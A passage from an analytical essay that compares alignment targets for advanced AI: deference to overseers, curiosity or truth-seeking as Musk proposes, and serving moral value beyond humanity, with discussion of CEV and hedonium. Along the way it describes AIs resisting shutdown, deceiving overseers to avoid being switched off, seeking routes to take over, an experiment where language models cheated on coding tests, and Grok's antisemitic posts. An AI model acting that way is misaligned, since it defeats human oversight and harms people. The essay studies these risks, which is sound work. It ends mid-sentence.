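Carlsmith prefers motives about actions mainly because small mistakes in them may do less harm. He compares recognising photographs of cats with creating the most cat-like image possible. A program with a slightly odd concept of "cat" can still label nearly every photograph correctly. But if it searches all possible images for the one that best fits its concept, the oddness is likely to dominate the result. Rejecting options that break the rules is more like labelling photographs, while choosing the best possible future is more like creating the image.

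He illustrates this with an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. In a situation where an AI that cared about honesty would be safe, one that cared about schmonesty might be safe too, as long as the two concepts agreed about the dangerous options. Similarly, two people can disagree about strange hypothetical cases and both still be honest. Even if an AI tried to perform the *most* schmonest action it could, that action need not involve seizing power.

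Carlsmith notes that people have argued that value is fragile, meaning that the best future according to slightly wrong values would be nearly worthless. He hasn't seen a comparable argument that corrigibility is fragile. Such an argument would have to show that slightly wrong rules for choosing actions probably lead to a catastrophic bid for power. It would also have to explain why existing models, in his view, already generalize fairly well to situations outside their training.

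This is a reason to expect that deference can work despite more error, but Carlsmith doesn't say how much more. Mislabelling a cat does almost no harm, whereas one wrong judgement about a chance to take over could do irreversible harm, and he agrees that the standard of reliability must be far higher. He also leaves aside AIs that behave well during training in order to mislead the people testing them. His optimism is mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research before anyone built a superintelligence.

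### Routes that the rules don't mention

An AI that wants money and refuses to lie may look for a way to take over without lying. Researchers call this the *nearest unblocked neighbour* problem. If an AI has 1,000 ways to seize power and its rules exclude 99% of them, it still has ten. According to Carlsmith, the same argument would apply to an AI with impeccable human morals, which could look for a virtuous way to take over.

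The argument is much weaker if the AI has only a few options. If security measures leave it with three risky ways to escape, rules against lying, copying itself and resisting shutdown might well cover them all. So Carlsmith wants developers to restrict what an AI can do and also shape what it wants. He also thinks people can name many of the worst actions in advance, that they could tell the AI to behave "corrigibly" instead of relying on a list, and that other AIs could help find gaps in the rules.

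Carlsmith also recommends giving the rules strong but limited weight. An AI that gives honesty only a little weight will lie if it gains enough by doing so, while one that puts honesty above everything else may become useless, because almost anything it says has some tiny chance of misleading someone.

The slides *Alignment UKAISI 2025* (2025), by contrast, claim that aligning an AI to "all human values" won't work, but that a small set of values in strict order of priority can guarantee that it respects an off switch. In one such design, deference comes first, followed by keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, avoiding large side effects and finally the task. No amount of success at the task can make up for a failure of deference. The accompanying proof allows for small errors in how well the AI has learned each value, but doesn't show that training a powerful AI would keep the errors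 that small.

A deeper objection is that corrigibility might conflict with intelligence. An AI that learns to achieve things in general will learn to protect itself from interference, because interference usually gets in the way. Yudkowsky compares making an exception for the AI's principal to teaching a system arithmetic while insisting that 222 + 222 = 555. Training might produce the exception in familiar cases, but he expects it to fail in new ones. Harms considers this perhaps the best argument against his proposal. When he wrote the proposal, he knew of no published experiment demonstrating the effect, though he thought it should be detectable in fairly simple agents.

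### What experiments have tested

Harms told Wiblin in 2025 that nobody had yet run a training experiment on corrigibility as an AI's only goal. He also knew of no benchmark for it. The closest experiments test whether an AI with some other goal can be made to accept correction.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to convert an ordinary goal into a corrigible one. An AI with the converted goal values each action as if it could prevent any change to itself without any loss. For example, if an action would earn 10 points with the AI left running and 0 if people shut it down, the AI counts it as worth 10 either way. It then gains nothing by actually preventing the shutdown.

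In two small simulated grid worlds, standard training methods failed to produce corrigible behaviour, but the converted goal succeeded. In a further experiment, three language models had to write code that passed a set of tests. The models cheated about 90% of the time, which was grounds for shutdown, and the experimenters' checks caught nearly all of the cheating. When the prompt told the models to pursue the converted goal, they no longer tried to avoid the shutdown, though the conversion wasn't meant to stop them cheating.

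This separates accepting correction from behaving well, which should be possible according to the theory of corrigibility. But the experimenters only told the language models to pursue the corrigible goal. The result shows that the models could follow a description of corrigibility, but not that training could make corrigibility their final goal or that this goal would survive as they became more capable.

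### Who gives the instructions

If deference works, the AI will do what its principal says, even if the principal is a terrible person. Harms accepts this. He thinks a corrigible AI ordered to build a bioweapon should check repeatedly that its principal understands the consequences, and then build it.

| What the AI wants | Its makers decide to retrain it | Its principal orders a bioweapon |
|---|---|---|
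| Diamonds | Resists if it can | Helps only if this leads to more diamonds |
| Human flourishing | Resists if it expects people to flourish less | Refuses |
| To be corrigible | Helps them | Checks that the principal is sure, then obeys |

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe this as a dilemma. An AGI that doesn't share its makers' goals might take power from humanity, but one that does would give whoever controlled it more power than any existing technology could, and they doubt anyone could be trusted with so much. A would-be dictator can't make much use of an AI that ignores orders, so progress in alignment increases the risk of misuse.

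They think the dilemma can be escaped in principle, because some alignment methods could reduce the danger of takeover without making misuse easier. But they argue that many current methods, and likely improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. To limit that risk, they recommend making AIs harder to manipulate, placing external controls on them and, above all, governing their use well.

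Herd thinks the most likely outcome is that engineers succeed but society fails. Believing that people can control superintelligence would encourage governments and companies to race to build it, and cruel people already seem over-represented among leaders. He hopes the people in charge would ask their AIs for advice and become wiser. Harms suggests a principal made up of about five wise and stable people, chosen by governments and acting by consensus. When a critic doubted that governments would choose such people, Harms said he didn't trust them to either. He thinks people should abandon the strategy if there is no good principal.

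So deference makes an AI easier to stop but tyranny harder to prevent. People who mainly fear an AI that nobody can stop will find this a good tradeoff, but those who mainly fear tyranny might prefer an AI that can refuse.

### What developers aim for

The two leading developers that publish detailed accounts of how their models should behave combine deference and values differently. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) considers an AI that cares only about conforming to an outside authority, such as a person, a company or the constitution itself. This AI would refuse to help with a bioweapon because the rules forbade it, not because it cared about the victims. Anthropic sees an advantage in this approach, since an AI without values of its own would have less reason to resist oversight. But if the AI ever stopped conforming, it would have no other ethics to guide it. Anthropic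 also worries that training for obedience and indifference could harm the rest of the AI's character, and that the resulting mind would be less human-like and so less familiar.

Anthropic therefore wants Claude to have good values, but to give higher priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude can object to an instruction or refuse to take part, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage its work or try to escape to avoid correction, even if its ethical reasoning seems to support doing so. The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, which limit Claude's own actions and don't give it a goal of preventing other people from doing the same things. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he published his essay, has a similar view of how an AI should treat rules.

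Harms thinks mixing deference with other values is a mistake, because those values could give the AI reasons to resist and so make deference more likely to fail. Anthropic wants the AI to have good values in case deference fails. Nobody has tested the two approaches against each other in an AI capable of successfully resisting its makers.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) relies more on instructions. It sets out a *chain of command* in which OpenAI's rules take priority over instructions from the developers who build products with the model, and developers' instructions take priority over users'. The model should pursue only goals that follow from this chain, not others such as preserving itself, avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. When it works independently, it should stay within the scope people have agreed to. This resembles Herd's proposal, except that some of OpenAI's rules forbid serious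 harm whatever a developer or user asks for.

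## The view that an AI aimed at truth or curiosity would be safe

Deference only helps while people can still give an AI orders that it will follow. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, doesn't expect that to last. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, he said it would be foolish to assume that people could control machines with a million times more intelligence than all living things. If he is right, people can only try to give the AI good values before they lose control of it. Musk proposes giving it the goal of understanding the universe, which is the best-known public proposal for a non-human-centred goal.

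### Why a curious AI might keep people

Musk first described the idea in April 2023, in Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*. He said he would build "TruthGPT", an AI that would be unlikely to wipe out humans because they are an interesting part of the universe. When he launched xAI that July, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking, since a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). In a transcript of the launch on Readwise, he says he loves Mars but finds it much less interesting than Earth, which has people on it.

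The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI whose final goal is to understand the universe will want to study whatever is interesting.
2. Humanity is more interesting than what would be there without it.
3. An AI that wants to study something has a reason to keep it in existence.
4. So the AI will keep humanity in existence.

Musk would rather aim an AI at truth or curiosity than program morality into it. NBC San Diego reported that he thinks programming morality requires too many judgement calls. He also worries that an AI with a built-in morality could flip to the opposite one. People call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's evil counterpart in Nintendo's games.

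Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), sympathises with the first reason because he finds it creepy to give an AI the values of one particular culture. He sees little evidence for the second. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard against praising Hitler, and he had never seen it flip and start praising him. If the effect were real, a curious AI could also flip and start preferring moon rocks to people.

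By 2026, Musk was arguing that the same goal would lead an AI to adopt others. He told Patel that an AI can't understand the universe unless it exists, so it will want intelligence to survive and spread. He said it will also want humanity to continue, because it will be curious about where humanity is going. And it will have to seek the truth, because an AI with false beliefs would only think it understood things. He warned that making an AI say things it doesn't believe could drive it insane. Particle.news' *Musk Says AI Must Pursue Truth, Beauty and Curiosity to Stay Safe* reports that he made a similar point to the entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath.

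SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors, defines truth seeking as the "relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality". It describes Grok as built on Musk's mission to enable humanity to understand the universe. In his safety argument, by contrast, the goal is for the AI itself to understand the universe. An AI can pursue that goal without humans, but it can't help humanity understand anything if there are no humans.

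In August 2026, Musk reportedly told staff at Cursor, a company SpaceX had bought, that AI would inevitably become impossible to control and that SpaceX should therefore build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, asks why it would matter who built it first if nobody could control it. It could matter if the first builder got to choose the AI's values, but the outcome would then depend on whether curiosity is a good choice and whether anyone can instil it.

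### Two formulas for curiosity

Machine-learning researchers have been building "curious" agents since the early 1990s, for practical reasons. An agent rewarded only for reaching the exit of a maze gets no guidance along the way, so researchers add an *intrinsic reward* for exploring. This requires a formula for how interesting something is.

The original formula rewards *prediction error*. If the agent's model assigned probability p to an observation, the surprise is −log<sub>2</sub>(p) bits, which is also the length of an efficient code for that observation.

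The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber later proposed rewarding *compression progress* instead. When a model discovers a pattern, it can record the same data in fewer bits, and the reward is the saving:

reward = (bits needed before learning) − (bits needed after learning)

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he identifies how interesting something is with the steepness of the learning curve.

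Suppose an agent can watch one of three screens, each showing 100 binary digits. The table's figures for the learnable pattern are invented.

| What the screen shows | Bits needed before learning | Bits needed after learning | Reward for prediction error | Reward for compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern the agent already knows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A pattern it can learn | 80 | 30 | 80 | 50 |
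| Coin tosses | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error will watch coin tosses forever, because even a perfect model gives heads a probability of 1/2, so every toss earns it one bit of reward. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda et al., 2018) reports that agents learned to play many Atari games from curiosity alone, but that in a random environment even an agent with a perfect model will seek out whatever is most random. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, because such an agent would keep watching a television that shows random pictures. One attempted fix makes the agent ignore anything it can't affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this fails if the agent has the remote control, since it can then affect what the television shows.

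An agent rewarded for compression progress will watch a learnable pattern until it has learned it, then look for something else. Schmidhuber writes in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) that such an agent "will get bored by things that already are compressible".

Progress is harder to measure than the table suggests. An agent that has just seen a coin land heads can adjust its model to expect heads, which reduces its error on that toss but doesn't help it predict the next one. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested an agent rewarded for this kind of improvement in a simulated world where some squares were random. The agent spent only 15% of its early training in the predictable region, and its model finished with an average error of 2.94, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. The result comes from one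 small world, and other ways of estimating progress do better. Endless novelty can also hold an agent's attention indefinitely. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes an agent that would ignore a television flipping between a few familiar pictures but could watch forever if the pictures were always new.

These formulas show how much Musk's second premise depends on what "interesting" means. Static is more interesting than people under the prediction-error formula, while people are more interesting under the compression-progress formula, but only as long as the AI is still learning from them. Both formulas were meant to help small agents explore, and nobody has proposed either one as the goal of a superintelligence.

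The "truth-seeking" half of the proposal has the opposite weakness. At the launch, Musk described truth-seeking as minimizing the error between what the AI thinks is true and what is true. An AI could reduce that error by making the world simpler. Alexander imagines an AI whose goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and which destroys the solar system because it can be completely certain about empty space.

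### From interesting to alive, free and well

Even if designers found a formula that rated people as more interesting than static, rocks and empty space, a curious AI might still harm them. Alexander points out that scientists find fruit flies interesting, and their experiments usually harm the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations. After a thousand years of studying human happiness, it might want to replace people with intelligent lizards.

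Musk mostly compares humanity with rocks, but a superintelligence would have other options. The figures below are invented.

| Use of the same matter and energy | Knowledge gained |
|---|---|
| Leave it as rock | 1 |
| People living as they choose | 50 |
| People in controlled experiments | 200 |
| Simulations of people | 500 |

The second premise is true, because the AI learns 50 times as much from people living freely as it does from rock. But an AI that put everything into the best option would still run only simulations. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply their general argument about efficiency to a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else, and conclude that it would be lethal.

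When Patel asked why an AI wouldn't find robots more interesting than people, Musk replied that variety matters as well as quantity. He argued that eliminating humanity would free up resources for only slightly more identical robots, and the AI would lose everything it could have learned from watching humanity develop.

This is a better argument than the comparison with Mars, and the table can be adapted to test it. Suppose the second project of any kind teaches the AI half as much as the first, the third teaches it a third as much, and so on. The tenth simulation is then worth 500/10 = 50, and the fourth experiment is worth 200/4 = 50. An AI with enough resources for 15 projects would run ten simulations and four experiments, and would leave one population free. So Musk is right that a preference for variety could save some people, but the same preference would put four times as many into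 experiments. If the AI could learn everything it wanted to know about free people from simulations, it wouldn't keep any people free.

A defender could reply that the AI couldn't learn everything that way. It would need real people to check its simulations against. Extinction is also irreversible, so an AI that doesn't know what it will want to study in a million years has a reason to be careful. And it would have to leave some people alone to find out what people do when nobody interferes with them. I think this is the best case for expecting a curious AI to leave people free. But an observer who doesn't want to disturb people also won't cure their diseases, and the argument gives the AI no more reason to keep eight billion people than to keep one small population.

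Patel also pointed out that humans are trying to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees to spread across it. Musk answered that people have set up protected areas for chimpanzees when they could have exterminated them. Asked whether that was the best humans could hope for, he said he thought Grok would care about expanding human civilization, and that he would remind it to. Reminding it is probably sensible, but this adds a human-centred goal to the original one, and if an AI has to be told to care about people, its curiosity isn't what keeps them safe.

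Musk doesn't claim that any of this is certain. He told Patel that "these things are only probabilities" and that trying was better than not trying. He also said he was very pro-human and wanted humans to be "along for the ride". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, reads him as content with any future in which the AIs are conscious and intelligent. Someone with that view could accept the proposal even if people didn't survive, but would need to explain why such a future was good.

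### Finding out the truth and telling it

An AI can seek the truth without telling it, though part of the appeal of a truth-seeking AI is that it sounds honest. Patel pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, and that their skill at physics didn't make people want them to have more power. Musk replied that people trapped in a system don't necessarily believe in it.

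Patel also asked what would stop an AI from lying to people about its work. Musk said that "reality is the best verifier", because a rocket with a design error will blow up. This is a good test of whether the AI understands rockets, but not of whether it has told its makers everything the rocket can do. An AI that wanted to understand the universe would have a reason to deceive anyone who might switch it off before it had finished.

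Musk's answer to this problem was to build tools for looking inside an AI and tracing where a mistake or an attempted deception came from. If those tools worked, they would help with an AI that had almost any goal.

Honesty towards people could still make an AI much easier to oversee. A defender of this view could therefore keep the rule that the AI must not deceive anyone, but drop the claim that truth should be its final goal. This more modest proposal would fit well with deference.

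### Whether anyone could make an AI curious

Yudkowsky and Soares also make their usual objection about aiming an AI at a goal, that training it to seek truth wouldn't make it robustly care about truth. Alexander illustrates this with an AI that earns rewards for acting curious. It uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to Neptune's moons and passes every test, but it might have learned to be curious only about things that already exist. Once powerful enough, it might forbid people to have children, because children would make the world more complicated.

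Alexander acknowledges that the same difficulty affects any target, but he thinks curiosity is a worse choice than obedience for several reasons. Companies can test obedience on ordinary office work long before anyone builds a superintelligence, and it is unclear what office work a maximally curious AI would do. A curious AI might also prefer studying insects to helping with alignment research, which an obedient AI could do. Mistakes could also be more harmful, since an AI that learned a slightly wrong version of curiosity might perform vivisection.

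Choosing obedience is also easier to reverse than choosing curiosity. If Musk had an obedient AI, he could order it to be curious and then order it to stop if it began dissecting people. If he made curiosity its final goal, he couldn't take that back. This argument assumes that an obedient superintelligence is possible, which Musk doubts. But if he isn't sure that it's impossible, being able to change course is a good reason to try obedience first.

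### Grok in July 2025

Grok is the closest thing to a test of the proposal, though not a very close one. On 8 July 2025 it posted attacks on Jews on X, Musk's social network, and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said it was "aware of recent posts made by Grok" and was working to remove them (Fortune, 2025). Fortune's view was that Musk had put speed ahead of safety.

Yudkowsky and Soares connect the episode to a line in Grok's *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before a user's message. The line told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", and complained that the deeper problem was in the underlying model. Grok also sometimes answered as if it were Musk. xAI eventually had to tell it not to look up what Musk, the company or Grok itself had said about controversial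 topics.

The instruction required good evidence, which Grok's posts plainly lacked, so the problem wasn't just an omission from the instructions. If Musk's diagnosis is right, training had made Grok inclined to go along with users, and a sentence about evidence wasn't enough to overcome that. The later instruction dealt with one symptom. Even if its makers tell it to seek the truth, a model that answers a controversial question by finding out what its owner thinks isn't doing so in any useful sense. Musk next planned to train new versions on data without the content he blamed, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this will fix the underlying problem.

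Yudkowsky and Soares say the truth-seeking plan "has already publicly misfired". That is fair if the plan was to get truthful behaviour by asking for it. But a line in a system prompt doesn't give a model a final goal, and nothing suggests that Grok had the goal of understanding the universe for its own sake. Its behaviour is therefore no evidence about whether an AI with that goal would keep people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that how developers train a young AI to talk has little bearing on what it will pursue as a superintelligence. By that reasoning, Grok's posts would be weak evidence about a superintelligence even if they had been perfectly polite. xAI could also delete the posts and rewrite the instructions, because Grok had no way to stop it.

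## The view that an AI should serve moral value beyond humanity

Musk recommends curiosity partly because he thinks it would keep people safe. Some philosophers and AI researchers reject a human-centred goal for moral reasons. They point out that humans are one species among many that can suffer, and that humans have often been badly mistaken about right and wrong. On this view, an AI powerful enough to shape the whole future should serve whatever is good, even if people don't want it.

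### Why human values might be a bad thing to copy

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that humanity's moral record gives little reason for confidence, and that giving an AI human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. For much of history, for example, many people accepted slavery, and a superintelligence with the values of the time might have made it permanent. Yudkowsky imagines the ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence to arrange glorious deaths in battle. People today may be making equally bad moral mistakes.

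*Evolutionary debunking arguments* give a reason to expect such mistakes. In outline:

1. Natural selection had a large influence on what people value.
2. It favoured values that helped our ancestors leave descendants, whether or not those values were correct.
3. So the fact that a value seems right to people is poor evidence that it is right.

Dale and Saad adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true (one species of baobab does come from Australia), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

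Some versions of the argument target only certain values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines selfish values but not universal benevolence, since concern for distant strangers did little to help people pass on their genes. François Jaquet argues that people rank humans above other animals because of tribal tendencies. If he is right, an AI that copied human values would copy this prejudice and might act on it for billions of years.

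Other versions cast doubt on all moral values, and these are much harder to use in support of a different goal for AI. If evolution has distorted every moral judgement, it has also distorted the judgement that an AI should do what is right instead of what people want. Anyone using such an argument to support a goal beyond humanity therefore has to explain why evolution left some values undistorted.

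Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments "extremely controversial" and don't claim that they succeed. Also, if human values are only slightly wrong, an AI that copied them would miss the best outcome but might still produce a tolerable one.

Even an unsound argument can reasonably make a designer less confident. Suppose she is 60% sure that only humans matter and 40% sure that all sentient beings do. An AI could make food cheaper by doubling the number of factory farms, which scores +10 on the first view and −1,000 on the second. She will approve the plan if she follows the view she finds more likely, but reject it if she weighs both views by their probability, because the plan then scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−1,000) = −394. The second method accounts for the stakes, but it requires a common scale for two moral theories, and philosophers don't agree on how to construct one.

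### Aiming at whatever is right

Another option is to leave the moral thinking to the AI. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that if ethics is a matter of thinking well, a superintelligence could easily be better at it than people. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a goal he calls *moral rightness*. The designers tell the AI to do whatever is morally right, and it works out what that is, perhaps starting from what people mean by "morally right". If it finds no suitable moral truths, it falls back on what humanity would want on reflection, or shuts itself down.

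The instruction is short and avoids having to decide whose wishes count. But Yudkowsky objects that "right" is only a word until someone turns it into a question an AI can compute. Designers who have no idea what it means can't say that an AI that counts paperclips is computing rightness incorrectly. If they are sure it is, they must know something about what rightness involves, and they need to get that knowledge into the AI.

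His own answer is that rightness depends on what people would decide after learning more and thinking better. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* sets out this theory. If it is correct, "do what is right" is much the same instruction as "do what we would want on reflection".

Many philosophers think moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone would decide, and in that case the AI needs some other way to find it. Philosophers usually test a moral theory by checking whether it implies anything repugnant. A commenter on *Superintelligence 24* (Grace, 2015) worries that an AI without our evolutionary history might lack the intuitions needed to begin. Designers could supply human intuitions, but evolutionary debunking arguments cast doubt on those intuitions.

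Language models make it easier to point to the concept because they have learned how people use the word "right", but they have also learned people's moral mistakes. An AI that followed ordinary usage could repeat the errors that this target was supposed to avoid. To correct them, it would need a standard other than ordinary usage. Most of the specification problem is therefore still a problem in moral theory, even though the instruction is short.

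An AI that takes moral arguments seriously can also be argued into something terrible. Dale and Saad imagine one that correctly learns to distrust prejudice against animals because the prejudice has tribal origins. It might then distrust people's special concern for their friends and families for the same reason. They think it is safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much. A bad response to one philosophical argument could make almost any safe AI dangerous, whereas a good response won't make a dangerous AI safe.

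One proposal is to give power to a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of them agree. A proposed test would have three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The experimenters would invent evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad, then ask the copies to vote on killing someone in exchange for a slightly bigger budget. If each copy had an independent 10% chance of voting yes, all three would do so 0.1% of the time. But copies of one model may share weaknesses, so the real risk could be much closer to 10%.

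### When the right answer has no place for people

Hedonistic utilitarianism holds that the right act is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. If the AI discovered that this theory was true, Bostrom thinks it might convert the accessible universe into *hedonium*, matter organised to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. A human brain is unlikely to be the most efficient design, so everyone would probably die. The AI would have understood and followed its instructions. It would also have a reason to stop people from interfering, because any delay would mean less pleasure.

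Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the AI sets aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals and converts the rest into hedonium. That would leave about a hundred billion galaxies to convert, so the reserve would be roughly one part in 10<sup>11</sup> of the total. He is inclined to prefer this compromise. He admits that this means not always putting morality first, but considers it consistent with "placing great weight on morality".

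Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disagrees. He argues that the other galaxies are irrelevant to the decision about this one, because they will be full of hedonium either way. He supposes that the Milky Way could support 10<sup>24</sup> thriving beings as a reserve, or 10<sup>45</sup> even happier ones as hedonium. Choosing the reserve would then mean giving up 10<sup>21</sup> happy beings for each one it contained. He compares Bostrom's appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström shares the preference for the reserve and doesn't know what he would do. He only denies that someone who chose it would be giving morality great weight.

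His objection is strong if hedonistic utilitarianism is true. People who think that beings who never exist can't be wronged will reject the comparison with murder, but they have already rejected the theory that makes hedonium the right answer.

Another reason for a reserve, raised by a commenter on Grace's post, is that the AI might still be unsure about morality after a great deal of thought. Suppose it scores the best possible future as 1 under each moral theory it considers, and some theory other than hedonism holds that humanity's survival is most of what matters. A reserve then lowers the score by 10<sup>−11</sup> if hedonism is true and raises it by nearly 1 if the other theory is, so it is worth having unless the AI is almost completely certain of hedonism. A hedonist could reply that this scoring is unfair because it treats one galaxy of people as comparable to a hundred billion galaxies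 of pleasure.

The same commenter suggests that people may be more likely to build the AI properly if their descendants will let them use some of the galaxy's resources for themselves. But a reserve can't satisfy everyone. Another commenter notes that some moral views may be incompatible even if the people who hold them live far apart. If one group wants a galaxy of noble struggle and another thinks suffering is bad wherever it occurs, putting them in different galaxies won't settle the disagreement.

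Bostrom also considers a less demanding target, *moral permissibility*, under which the AI would do what humanity would want on reflection unless that was morally forbidden. This protects people only if morality leaves the AI some choice. Under the hedonistic theory Bostrom describes, an act is permissible only if no alternative produces a better balance of pleasure over suffering, so even the reserve is forbidden.

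| What the AI discovers about morality | Target: moral rightness | Target: moral permissibility | Target: what humanity would want on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| It must produce as much pleasure as possible | Hedonium everywhere | Hedonium everywhere | Probably a future with people in it |
| Some acts are forbidden and the rest are optional | Avoids forbidden acts but has no guidance on the rest | Does what people would want, without the forbidden acts | Does what people would want, perhaps including forbidden acts |
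| There are no moral truths | Needs a fallback | Needs a fallback | Carries on as before |

Nobody knows which row describes the real world, and designers would have to choose a column before finding out.

### The welfare of all sentient beings

Designers could decide for themselves that moral value lies in the welfare of every being that can feel. A powerful AI would change the lives of animals as well as people, and animals can suffer whether or not anyone considers their interests. An AI that served only human wishes might expand factory farming if people kept wanting cheap meat.

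To pursue this target, the AI would need to know which beings are sentient and how much each one's welfare counts. A common rough estimate is that 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time, compared with about eight billion people. The weights in the table are invented.

| Weight of one insect, if a person counts as 1 | All insects together | Compared with all people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 10<sup>12</sup> | 125 times as much |
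| 1 in 1 billion | 10<sup>10</sup> | Slightly more |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 10<sup>7</sup> | About a thousandth as much |

With the first weight, the AI would work mainly for insects and treat people as a minor concern, while with the last it could almost ignore insects. The target can be stated in one sentence, but the choice of weight could determine most of what the AI does. No experiment can currently show which weight is right, or whether insects feel anything.

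The AI could also create new beings, and it would favour whichever kind produced the most welfare per unit of matter. If its theory of consciousness wrongly implied that a certain simple computation was blissful, the AI might replace every person and animal with machinery that felt nothing. A goal that requires keeping people alive is less vulnerable to this mistake, because almost nobody doubts that people are conscious.

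Häggström describes another way in which pursuing the target could harm the beings it is meant to help. If every sentient life contains more suffering than pleasure, the highest achievable total of pleasure minus suffering is zero, in a world with no sentient beings. An AI that maximized this total would try to exterminate them all. Most people say they are happy, but Häggström sees no reason why evolution couldn't have deluded them about this.

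Another objection is that most people have never agreed to have an AI weigh their interests against those of insects, so a company that built such an AI would be imposing its own moral theory on everyone else. A defender could answer that animals never agreed to be ruled by humans. That is a fair reply about justice, but people who feel excluded could still oppose the project or build a rival AI.

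### Accepting AI as humanity's successor

Some people think it would be fine, or even good, for AIs to replace humanity. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk on AI succession that people should prepare for AIs to succeed them rather than resist it. The philosopher Nick Land rejects the orthogonality thesis and argues that a mind devoted to improving its own intelligence will outcompete minds with other goals.

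Even if Land is right about who would win, that doesn't show that the winner would be worth having. An AI that could outcompete humanity might be conscious and have a wonderful life, or it might feel nothing and fill the universe with diamonds. People usually hope that their descendants will enjoy their lives and care about one another, and it would be odd to hope for less from an AI successor.

Soares makes a similar point in a 2023 essay, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He would be happy with a future full of strange artificial minds having fun in ways he could barely understand, but he worries that AIs built by current methods would leave a future with no fun in it. The wish for other minds to flourish in their own way is itself a human value, and an AI won't share it just because it is intelligent.

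Defenders of succession can still make a moral case for giving AIs some freedom. Dale and Saad note that if AI systems are moral patients, people might owe them a say in their own values. But someone who wants a worthy successor has to explain what would make it worthy, and then get an AI to meet that standard. Sutton's position avoids the specification problem only if any successor is acceptable.

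### Whether a human-centred target has to be selfish

Several of these objections assume that an AI with human values would serve what people want now. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), it would serve what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but wouldn't help him, whereas giving him box B would follow his *volition*.

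The same idea applies to moral mistakes. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred would be horrified by this wish once the hatred faded, the AI wouldn't count it as part of his volition. Yudkowsky distinguishes being human from being "humane", which means being what people wish they were, and CEV is supposed to include that wish.

With CEV, the ancient Greeks could have avoided locking in their own values by asking for what they would want after learning more facts and hearing more arguments. If they had seen the result in advance, they might have been appalled that it included no glorious deaths.

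When people disagree, the AI would weigh their wishes by strength. Suppose 60% of people have a preference of strength 1 and 10% have an opposing preference of strength 10. In a group of 100 people, the totals are 60 and 100, so the minority prevails. Yudkowsky thinks vegans could therefore protect animals without seizing control of the AI, because few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence had made everyone rich. He also wants it to be easier for people's wishes to block an action than to require one.

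Concern for animals would then affect the AI through the people who care about them. Yudkowsky doesn't want to extrapolate the wishes of mammals directly. He argues that if this is a good idea, people will conclude on reflection that the AI should do it, whereas building it in might make a mistake permanent. An animal's extrapolated wishes could also be very strange, and caring about its welfare doesn't require giving it a vote.

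He recognises that similar reasons would allow the AI's builders to extrapolate only their own wishes. So he adds a political reason for including every living person, which is that people can object to being left out and animals can't. This may work well to avoid a fight, but it doesn't show that animals matter less. One commenter doubts it would even avoid a fight, because others could argue for weighting people by wealth, or for including the dead or future generations.

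CEV might also correct for evolution's distortions. Dale and Saad point out that if people would want such arguments taken into account, an AI that follows their preferences has to consider them. Grace similarly suggests that such an AI would look for objective morality if people care about it. So CEV could reach the same answer as moral rightness, but only if reflection leads people there. A distortion that survived reflection would remain in the AI's goal.

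Yudkowsky considers a worse possibility, in which 90% of people would approve, even on reflection, of creating artificial people and enslaving them. He proposes a check:

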